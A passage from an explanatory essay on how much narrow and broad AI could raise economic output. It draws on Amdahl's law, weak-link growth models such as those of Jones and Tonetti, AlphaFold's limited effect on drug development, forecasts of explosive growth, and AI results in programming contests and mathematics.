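The early evidence mostly favours the view that the main bottleneck is something other than predicting protein structures. Hill and Stein found no clear shift in early drug research towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 had newly predicted, although their estimate was imprecise. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that AI-discovered drugs in general have passed Phase I nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40–65% historically, but only about 40% have passed Phase II, which is no better than usual. We would expect these results if AI were producing safer molecules with better drug-like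 properties but not choosing better targets. The Phase I advantage may also come from choosing familiar targets, which are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems.

These figures are a weak test of AlphaFold because they come from only 75 drugs that had entered trials by 2023. Work on most of them must have started before AlphaFold2 was available, and 67 were still in trials.

Phase II results for drugs designed with AlphaFold3 or IsoDDE would be a much better test. If these drugs pass clearly more often than other drugs against the same targets, poor molecules were a large part of the problem and better design tools should lead to many more medicines. If they do well in Phase I but fail as often as usual in Phase II, the main bottleneck is choosing the target. Comparing drugs against the same targets matters because a company could otherwise raise its success rate by avoiding difficult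 diseases.

A few successes won't show whether drugs have become more likely to pass Phase II. If the normal pass rate is 30%, five or more drugs out of ten would pass by chance about 15% of the time, but 25 or more out of 50 would pass by chance less than 1% of the time.

Rentosertib's Phase III trial tests a different claim, that AI can find good targets. Success would be encouraging because TNIK had no established link to the disease, and choosing targets is the harder problem. But one good target could be luck, and AI has already led to at least one poor choice. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' ALS drug, which the company identified with AI, didn't get beyond an early trial.

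If Isomorphic Labs starts its first trial in 2027, its first Phase II results could arrive by about 2030. Phase II results from enough of its drugs to distinguish a real improvement from luck would probably take several more years.

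## How much can a perfect machine for one task add to total output?

If AlphaFold cuts one year from a 12-year drug project, the project still lasts 11 years. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967), he argued that extra processors would speed up computers less than many people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one step after another.

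Textbooks write the law like this:

Speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/k]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. In an example from Saylor Academy, 95% of a program's work can run on many processors at once. If the program takes 20 hours on one processor, the other 5% still takes an hour no matter how many processors people add, so the program can run at most 20 times as fast.

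Most narrow machines improve only a small part of a job. If a step takes 10% of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole job about 5% faster. Making the step ten times as fast makes the job 10% faster, and unlimited speed makes it 11% faster. A machine that is a million times as fast as a person therefore adds little more than one that is ten times as fast.

### When one mistake ruins the product

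In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals between parts of a rocket, too brittle to work. Conversable Economist notes that the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, in which a product needs many steps and a failure at any of them can ruin it:

Expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product needs ten tasks to go well and each does 95% of the time, the firm gets about 60% of the full value on average. A perfect machine for one task raises this to 63%, a gain of about 5%. Making all ten tasks 99% reliable would raise it to 90%.

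The gain therefore depends on how often people got the task wrong, not on how much better the machine is than the best human. It also depends on the firm's other nine tasks. If those go well only 80% of the time, the same perfect machine adds less than one percentage point.

Kremer's model is about mistakes, but a task can also hold back the others when too little of it gets done. Charles Jones developed this version of the weak-link idea in 2011, before he wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

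### Calculating the gain from a task's share of spending

Jones and Tonetti combine an economy's tasks with this formula:

Y = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ is the amount of the first task, and α₁ is how important that task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and kneading becomes 10% cheaper relative to baking, a bakery raises its ratio of kneading to baking by only about 5%.

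When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the quantity of one task grows without limit, its term in the bracketed sum falls to zero. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an economy has two equally important tasks, with 100 units of each. Output is 100. If one task becomes unlimited, output rises only to 200, because the other task is still scarce.

The gain for a task with share s of total spending follows in three steps:

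1. In a competitive market, each task's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. All the other tasks together make up 1 − s of the sum.
2. When the task becomes unlimited, its part of the sum falls to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum.
3. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1). This power is negative, so a smaller sum means more output, and output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

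This calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed. But if software became free and unlimited, programmers and their equipment could move to other tasks. If they were just as useful there, those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times the resources they had before. Output would then rise by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Charles Jones puts software at 2% of American GDP, which gives these results:

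| σ | Gain with other tasks fixed | Gain if people and equipment move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 50% |

The limit on the gain rises as σ approaches one. At σ = 0.99, unlimited software would multiply output more than sevenfold, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite.

Charles Jones told a Stanford audience in 2026 that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer. This estimate holds other tasks fixed and assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5. The gain would roughly double if programmers found equally useful work elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a smaller gain.

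The 2% share is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industry, which includes software companies and made up less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021. That industry leaves out programmers who work for banks, hospitals and carmakers. If the true share were 4%, the gains at a σ of 0.5 would still be small, at 4.2% and 8.5%.

The assumptions matter much more when the automated tasks make up a larger share of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, a third of GDP by their estimate, would raise GDP by only about 18% with a σ of 0.3. But this assumes that the people who did that work add nothing to the remaining tasks. If they were just as useful there, the gain would be 78%. An accountant can't immediately become an electrician, so the short-run gain should be nearer 18%, and the long-run gain could be well above that.

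When σ is 0.5 and other tasks are held fixed, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. Ten times as much software would raise output by 1.8%, and a million times as much would raise it by 2.0%.

Losses are much larger than gains. Cutting the amount of software to a hundredth would reduce output by about two-thirds, because every other task needs some software. Charles Jones similarly concludes in the summary of his essay that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. For example, someone could use an AI system superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. A narrow machine could therefore have a large economic effect by damaging a task that everyone depends on, even if improving that task would add little.

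### Small improvements and shrinking shares

Estimating how much a small improvement raises total output does not require knowing σ. Hulten's theorem states that in an efficient economy, the percentage rise in total output equals the percentage improvement in an industry's productivity multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If software makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 1% more productive, GDP rises by about 0.02%. Nordhaus used the same logic when he multiplied the rate of improvement in computers by their share of capital.

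The theorem is misleading when applied to an enormous improvement without updating the share. If software stayed at 2% of spending while becoming a million times as plentiful, output would rise by about 32%. But when σ is 0.5 and other tasks are fixed, software's share falls to about 0.2% after the first tenfold improvement, so each further improvement adds very little.

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how spending moves towards work that doesn't become more productive. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did 200 years ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or people will stop becoming musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease.

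Suppose two industries each receive half of all spending, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, and one becomes ten times as productive. If workers can move freely between them, the improved industry's price falls to a tenth of the other's. People then buy about 3.2 times as much from it as from the other industry, but its share of spending falls from 50% to 24%, while the other's rises to 76%.

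Automating one task can benefit the people who do the remaining tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that helps with part of the job can make the rest more valuable.

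A perfect machine for one task raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Once the machine can do the task without limit, that task can't improve any further, and growth depends on the other tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how growth could have stayed steady as automation increased. Baumol's mechanism is part of the answer, because the industries that improve fastest make up a shrinking share of total output.

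### A machine that speeds up research

A narrow machine could have a larger effect in research, because new ideas keep the rest of the economy improving. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones said that AI's influence on research is arguably its most important economic effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) modelled how large this influence might be.

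His model applies to any research goal, such as a better solar cell or a longer life for people with heart disease. The rate of progress depends on three things: the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, θ. In simplified form:

Rate of progress ∝ [average of (output of each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

θ is another way of writing σ, since θ = (σ−1)/σ. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task greatly raises the result. If θ is −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5, the smallest numbers matter most.

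Benjamin Jones's distinction helps explain why test scores can overstate a machine's usefulness. An exam averages the results, so an AI system that gets nine of ten questions right scores 90%, but an engineer who gets one step in ten wrong may build a bridge that falls down.

The model assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it does the most good. The gain from unlimited machine skill is therefore the version in which resources can move. With θ at −1, it is:

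Multiple of the original rate of progress = 1 ÷ (1 − s)²

Here s is the share of research spending that goes to machines. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it does the task at least as cheaply as a person. If all its machines initially cost the same as people, their share of spending equals their share of tasks. Unlimited skill at 10% of tasks then multiplies the rate of progress by 1.23, and at 50% of tasks by four.

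If machines already do a task much more cheaply than people, that task receives a smaller share of spending, so further improvement adds less. Computers have made matrix inversion almost free, so making it another thousand times cheaper would barely affect a research budget.

About two-thirds of American research spending goes to labour. If all of the other third went to machines with unlimited skill, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But that third also pays for buildings, chemicals and instruments such as telescopes. If AI could do only half of the non-labour work, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

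An increase of that size would still matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, people would be about 50 times as rich in 150 years, instead of about 15 times. But the factor of 1.44 applies to the initial rate of progress. Evidence from past research suggests that each further percentage gain becomes harder to find, so the boost to growth would probably fade.

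### Superintelligence at only some tasks

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because growth rose by roughly 10 to 20 times after the industrial revolution. He then asks what it would take to reach that. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks and receive a third of the spending, and θ is −1. Even if machines had unlimited skill, the rate of progress could rise only this much:

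| Share of people's current research tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

No level of machine intelligence would make a tenfold increase possible until machines took over slightly more than half of people's research tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as they take over more tasks, from about 100 times their current level at 60% of tasks to about ten times at 80%.

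Benjamin Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If more than half of the tasks people do in a field can't be done on a computer, the geniuses would not make progress in that field ten times as fast. They could do much more in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. Jones also cites AlphaFold, which brought an enormous gain at one important task but did little to speed up drug design as a whole.

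Slow tasks hold back each research project, and slow industries then limit how much the research adds to total output. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 20% a year in industries that receive 10% of spending. Growth in the whole economy at first rises from 2% to 3.8%. But prices in those industries then fall quickly, and if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, their share of spending drops to about 4% after ten years. By then, growth in the whole economy has fallen back to about 2.8%, even though research in those industries has not slowed.

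### Is the elasticity really below one?

All of this depends on σ being below one. Most of the direct evidence concerns how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who reviewed many studies and favour an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) about 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than these estimates, so they chose 0.3, at the bottom of the range. When wages rise, firms do more of the tasks that already use machines and shift some tasks from people to machines. Both changes make capital look like a good replacement for labour, but σ measures only how well one task replaces another.

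The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests a σ below one.

For research, Benjamin Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields separately and estimated how team members' contributions combine. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical field. But the contributions of people working together may not combine in the same way as those of a person and a machine, or those of two different tasks.

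He also suggests looking for important research tasks that machines already do vastly better than people and checking whether progress exploded. Computers invert matrices millions of times faster than people, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

None of this evidence measures σ for software, protein structures or any other single task. One number for the whole economy is also a simplification, because some tasks, such as sending a letter and sending an email, substitute for each other very easily. There is good reason to think σ is below one on average, but much less reason to choose 0.3 over 0.7.

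The exact value of σ hardly matters for a task with a small share. At a share of 2%, the gain is between 0.9% and 10.6% for any σ from 0.3 to 0.8, whether or not resources can move. At a share of one-third, the same assumptions give a gain of 19% at the low end and more than seven times the original output at the high end. The argument against large effects is therefore quite strong for a narrow machine and much weaker for one that can do a third of all work.

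Spending shares also help show where the bottlenecks are. When σ is below one, a scarce task becomes expensive and takes a large share of spending. A task with a small share is usually one that people already have enough of. This assumes that people can buy more of the task. If a rule forbids it, or nobody yet knows how to do it, its share may be tiny even though solving the problem would be worth a great deal.

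### The long run

People can often work around a bottleneck if they have enough time, as factory owners did when they put up new buildings to suit electric motors.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes two assumptions in Jones and Tonetti's model. The first is that new ideas add to a common stock that improves tasks in general. Coey argues that firms have strong incentives to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. The second is that either a person or a machine does each task. If people and machines do the bottleneck tasks together, better machines could make the people faster too. Coey acknowledges that suggesting changes to these assumptions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

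Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither changes the calculation much for a single narrow machine. A firm that saves 2% of its costs has only slightly more money to spend on other bottlenecks. To have a larger effect, the machine would have to make solving those bottlenecks much more rewarding, as electric motors did for factory design, and the gain would then come from improving many tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) raises the more basic objection that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI, helped by general-purpose robots, will outperform people at every task that growth requires. It still expects other limits, such as energy. The disagreement is about how soon machines will do almost everything, and it doesn't imply that a machine for one task would have a large effect.

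### New uses for a cheap task

Amdahl's law assumes that people do a job of the same size as before. But someone with ten times as many processors may solve a larger problem, such as a more detailed weather forecast, instead of finishing the old one sooner. The improved part then makes up more of the work, so the other parts limit the overall gain less.

The same can happen in an economy. Suppose cheap software takes over enough other work that its tasks account for 10% of spending instead of 2%. Unlimited output of all those tasks would raise total output by 11% at a σ of 0.5, or by 23% if people and equipment could move to other tasks. The gain is larger because the software does a wider range of tasks, which is easier to achieve with a programmable computer than with a calculator or a chess engine.

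The formula gives a gain of zero for goods that don't exist yet, because they have no share of spending. Jones and Tonetti mostly avoid this problem by treating inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This works well for tractors but less naturally for the first X-ray image, which showed doctors what they previously couldn't see without surgery. Jones and Tonetti also tried adding entirely new kinds of goods, which made the model much more complicated but led to many of the same predictions.

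A narrow machine could add more to total output than its task's share of spending suggests if it makes a valuable new product possible. This is a better reason for optimism about AlphaFold than about the calculator, because biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions to study proteins they previously knew almost nothing about.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP may also miss some of the benefit. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell points out that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians can't add up haircuts, bread and software directly, so they average the growth of each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. A new product usually starts with a tiny weight, even if it later changes how people live.

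Free products have almost no weight in a calculation based on spending. Anyone can download Stockfish or look up a protein in AlphaFold's database without paying, so improvements to either add nothing directly to measured output. If people value these products highly, the calculation will understate the gain. That is a serious problem for comparing how well off people are, but it doesn't mean the unmeasured benefit is large enough to turn a small gain into an economic transformation.

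Health could be a more important omission from GDP, which counts what people spend on treatment but not the value they place on extra years of life. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI-based research gave people several more decades of healthy life, this might matter more to them than any increase in economic growth.

But health has weak links too. Benjamin Jones notes that the failure of any one of many organs can kill a person. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so adding decades of healthy life would require progress against many diseases at once.

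## When would automating more tasks make growth accelerate?

A perfect machine for one task raises output once, but automating one task after another can keep output growing. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of past American growth came from this process and then projected it forward. Most of the figures here come from their March 2026 draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

### Where the gain from automation comes from

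In the model, a firm uses a person or a machine for each task, whichever is cheaper. It switches to the machine as soon as the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do. Suppose kneading costs a bakery $100 a day, whether by hand or by machine, in the year it switches. If the machine's cost then falls by 3.6% a year relative to the cost of human work, the machine will cost about half as much as a person after 20 years.

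So the share of growth that economists attribute to automation depends on how much of the later improvement they count. If they count only the saving at the moment a task is automated, the share is zero. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms add to growth. Apple, for example, added almost nothing in its first year but a great deal over its whole history.

They split TFP growth into two parts:

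TFP growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × machines' lead

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises TFP. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. Machines and other capital earned an average of 35% of American private business income between 1950 and 2023, and TFP grew by 1.2% a year. That leaves two unknowns, which Jones and Tonetti estimated as follows:

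1. A measure of workers' productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Part of this growth came from automation, because workers whose tasks went to machines could concentrate on the remaining ones. Machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, this accounts for at least 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points.
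3. Baseline growth was therefore at most about −0.1% a year.
4. The machines' lead has to explain the rest of TFP growth, which requires a lead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

The official TFP figures already exclude the effect of better education, which makes it less surprising that people barely improved in 73 years. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates are at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than graduates were in 1950, and the answer is probably not much.

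The second step relies on their key assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. They justify this with an observation by Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used, that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines. Hard tasks take people a lot of time, so automating one frees a lot of labour. The assumption is plausible for threshing grain, which once employed huge numbers of people. But if machines often took over tasks that used little labour, people deserve more of the credit for growth.

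### How ChatGPT measured automation

No official statistics measure what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it instead of hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry. They asked it to list essential tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the results.

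By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The measure leaves out tasks that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers, so it may overstate how much of today's work machines do.

The results depend heavily on these estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their lead could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year, and baseline growth could explain almost all TFP growth. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

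### Why the number of tasks matters more than skill

Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP growth would have been 87% lower if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. The estimate depends on capital's share of income, which would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, because the third of tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap.

The machines' lead in productivity growth adds to TFP growth only in proportion to their share of income. A lead of 3.6 percentage points adds about 1.3 points when the share is 35%, but only about 0.2 points when it is 5%. Over the whole period, annual TFP growth falls by at least 1.0 percentage point as a result. A machine that keeps improving at the same tasks adds less and less to growth, so growth continues only if machines also take over new tasks.

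The 87% figure is less certain than the reasoning behind it. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. The higher figure is hard to believe because it would mean that TFP would have fallen after 1950 without further automation. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly if the machines had far fewer uses.

The result also varies by industry. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least half of TFP growth in software and retail over the next 30 years, but only an estimated 20% in computer manufacturing, where productivity seems to have grown mostly for other reasons.

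### Two simulations of the future

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. In what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and firms can afford more research.

Research also gets harder over time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth steady. In Jones and Tonetti's model, which includes this problem, research spending has to grow by 3% a year in the long run for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%.

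Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ. If total output rises by 1%, the resulting extra research eventually raises output per person by Φ%. Each round of gains is larger than the last if Φ is above one, so growth accelerates, but if Φ is below one the gains shrink and growth settles at a steady rate.

Jones and Tonetti ran the model once with machines improving as they have in American business as a whole, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry:

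| | Continuing the past | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Strength of feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite by around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

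Infinite income is mathematically possible in the model, but a real economy would run into other limits first. For example, Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

Even with very strong feedback, the explosion takes about 40 years because output depends on the tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the truth to be between them.

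They also tried three assumptions about the last tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the slower simulation. In the third case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. But if automation continues at its past pace, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth figures from the next few decades therefore couldn't show whether machines will eventually be able to do everything.

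A permanent limit on growth could still allow a very large one-time gain. Suppose machines could do unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for 95% of spending. With a σ of 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold if the amount of work on the remaining tasks stayed the same, or about 72-fold if everyone could move to those tasks and be just as productive there. At 2% growth, a 72-fold rise would take more than two centuries.

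### How much the forecasts have moved

The slower simulation is very close to the point where growth explodes. In the January 2026 version, its Φ was above one. By late March, it was 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year. Over the same ten weeks, the estimated gain in income by 2060 fell from 19% to 13%. The forecast for the next few decades is therefore more stable than the forecast for the distant future, where a small change in Φ determines whether growth settles or explodes.

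In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones showed faster growth than in earlier results for the simulation based on computers, reaching 13.0%. Bayesian Investor dates that figure to 2040. The results of the slower simulation had hardly changed.

Jones may also have lowered σ. Bayesian Investor gives a value of 0.2, and Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The weak-link formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, but 35% if σ is 0.3.

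### Why full automation could be different

Machines can already make other machines, but output also needs workers, which firms can't manufacture. If machines could do every task, the supply of workers would no longer limit output. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output. Capital then grows by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. In a fully automated economy, output would grow at the same rate. If machines became twice as productive, both would grow by 11% a year, and if four times as productive, by 27%. Growth would keep accelerating for as long as machines kept improving.

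In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks could prevent this if people still had to do some of the tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for growth about ten times faster than today's. Their main argument is that AI workers could multiply as fast as people build computers to run them. Doubling workers and machines roughly doubles output, and the new ideas from the extra workers raise it further. Human populations can't grow fast enough to sustain this. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks. They concluded that growth this fast is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

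Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) focused on feedback between fields of research. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can help researchers improve software. Even if the feedback within each field is too weak to make progress explode, the combined feedback within and between fields may be strong enough. But Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks apply here too, since chip research also requires factories and experiments.

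Another approach is to forecast automation from progress in AI instead of from past automation. *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power improves AI with models of automation and economic growth, and includes the cost of adjusting investment, which slows the transition. This approach makes sense if AI can take over tasks that earlier machines couldn't, but it requires an estimate of how much computing power each level of automation needs, and there is little historical evidence for such estimates.

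These models generally describe AI that can do most or all human work, so they don't imply that a superhuman chess program or protein predictor would cause explosive growth.

### Does the past still apply?

Coey criticises Jones and Tonetti for relying on decades of data when the last few years of AI progress may have changed how the economy works. Besides objecting to their assumptions about the direction of research and how people and machines share tasks, he raises three points about AI in particular:

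- AI may make research itself easier, for instance by finding and combining earlier work. A model fitted to past research would miss this.
- The model has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that mainly produces better AI.
- AI increasingly resembles a digital worker, and firms could add digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows.

The first point could change the long-run forecast considerably. In the model, φ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and Jones and Tonetti set it to −2. If AI raised φ to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. That might still take many decades, since it takes about four decades in the simulation with a Φ of 2.06.

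The third point is less damaging, because Jones and Tonetti's model treats a task that a digital worker can do alone as an automated task. Firms could add digital workers quickly, but people would still have to do the tasks that digital workers can't. The model would need to change more if digital workers could help people with those tasks.

Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about speed. The post predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show the effect of that change.

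That is a good reason not to treat the historical rate of automation as a limit, but the predicted speedup would be very large. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the past rate of 1.7% a year, it would take about 40 years to automate half of these. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people at every task that growth requires by 2030. To reduce people's share to 1% by then, automation would have to be about 25 times as fast as in the past, and ten times as fast as in the computer industry.

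The post's evidence for such a change comes mostly from tests of cognitive work. These include a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The author expects physical work to follow once engineers solve what he considers fairly ordinary problems with robot hardware. He thinks his forecast differs from Jones's almost entirely because they disagree about when robots will match people at general labour.

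Driverless cars are a reason for caution about how quickly more tasks will be automated. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Some vehicles could already finish a desert course, but replacing human drivers has taken much longer. General-purpose robots could face similar delays, although developers now have much better AI than they did in 2005.

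### The next ten years

Two papers estimate AI's effect on growth over the coming decade without assuming that growth explodes. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded in *AI and Growth* (2024) with an estimate of about 0.7 points.

Acemoglu used the same logic as Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in TFP equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of around 14%, TFP would rise by about 0.66% over the whole decade.

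Aghion and Bunel used the same method but questioned Acemoglu's inputs. The 23% figure, for example, came from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to AI that writes text and code. They argued that AI could affect more tasks, that more of them would be worth automating and that the savings could be larger. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Moderate changes to several inputs make a large difference. If AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 35% of their cost, TFP would rise by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how widely they assume firms will use AI and how much money it will save them, not in σ or the long-run feedback from research.

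Even the higher estimate is far below explosive growth and close to what Oliner and Sichel credited to information technology in the late 1990s. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a definition of transformative AI under which world output would grow by 20–30% a year. But neither estimate rules out faster growth later, because the method leaves out most of what AI might do for research.

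### Which tasks will still need people?

In most of these models, growth could accelerate enormously if machines did everything, but a few remaining human tasks could hold it back. The disagreement is mainly about which tasks will stay with people and for how long.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades people may keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that growth may not require sport, or perhaps dementia care.

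The answer depends partly on how growth is measured. Factories, mines and power stations don't need athletes or carers, so they could expand very quickly even if those jobs were still done by humans. But GDP reflects what people spend money on. If people wanted human carers even when robots were available, Baumol's cost disease could slow GDP growth again while industrial output kept growing rapidly.

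Firms may also be able to avoid a difficult task instead of automating it. A robot that can't rewire an old house may be able to install standard wiring in a new one designed for robots. Firms would have a stronger reason to redesign their work than factory owners had with electric motors, because machines could do almost everything else. But redesign is slow when it means replacing buildings, and it may not be possible when the customer wants a person to do the work.

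## Has superhuman performance in coding and mathematics raised output more widely?

Large AI models can now write code and prove theorems better than most people. Because the same model can do both, these models are a test of whether a superhuman system has a larger effect when it can also help with related tasks.

Software is the best place to look for an effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and record almost every step of their work. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million changes by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States.

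### Where the superhuman claim holds

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models, running outside the official ranking, solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11. But contest problems are short and completely specified, and a computer checks the answers. Ordinary programming also involves finding out what users want and repairing old code that nobody fully understands.

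AI companies' own tests show a similar divide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but that the same models often failed at complex debugging.

In mathematics, the strongest evidence comes from problems that experts had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results produced by an early version of the company's model Astra. OpenAI says each result resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists the fields, which include high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and lattice cryptography.

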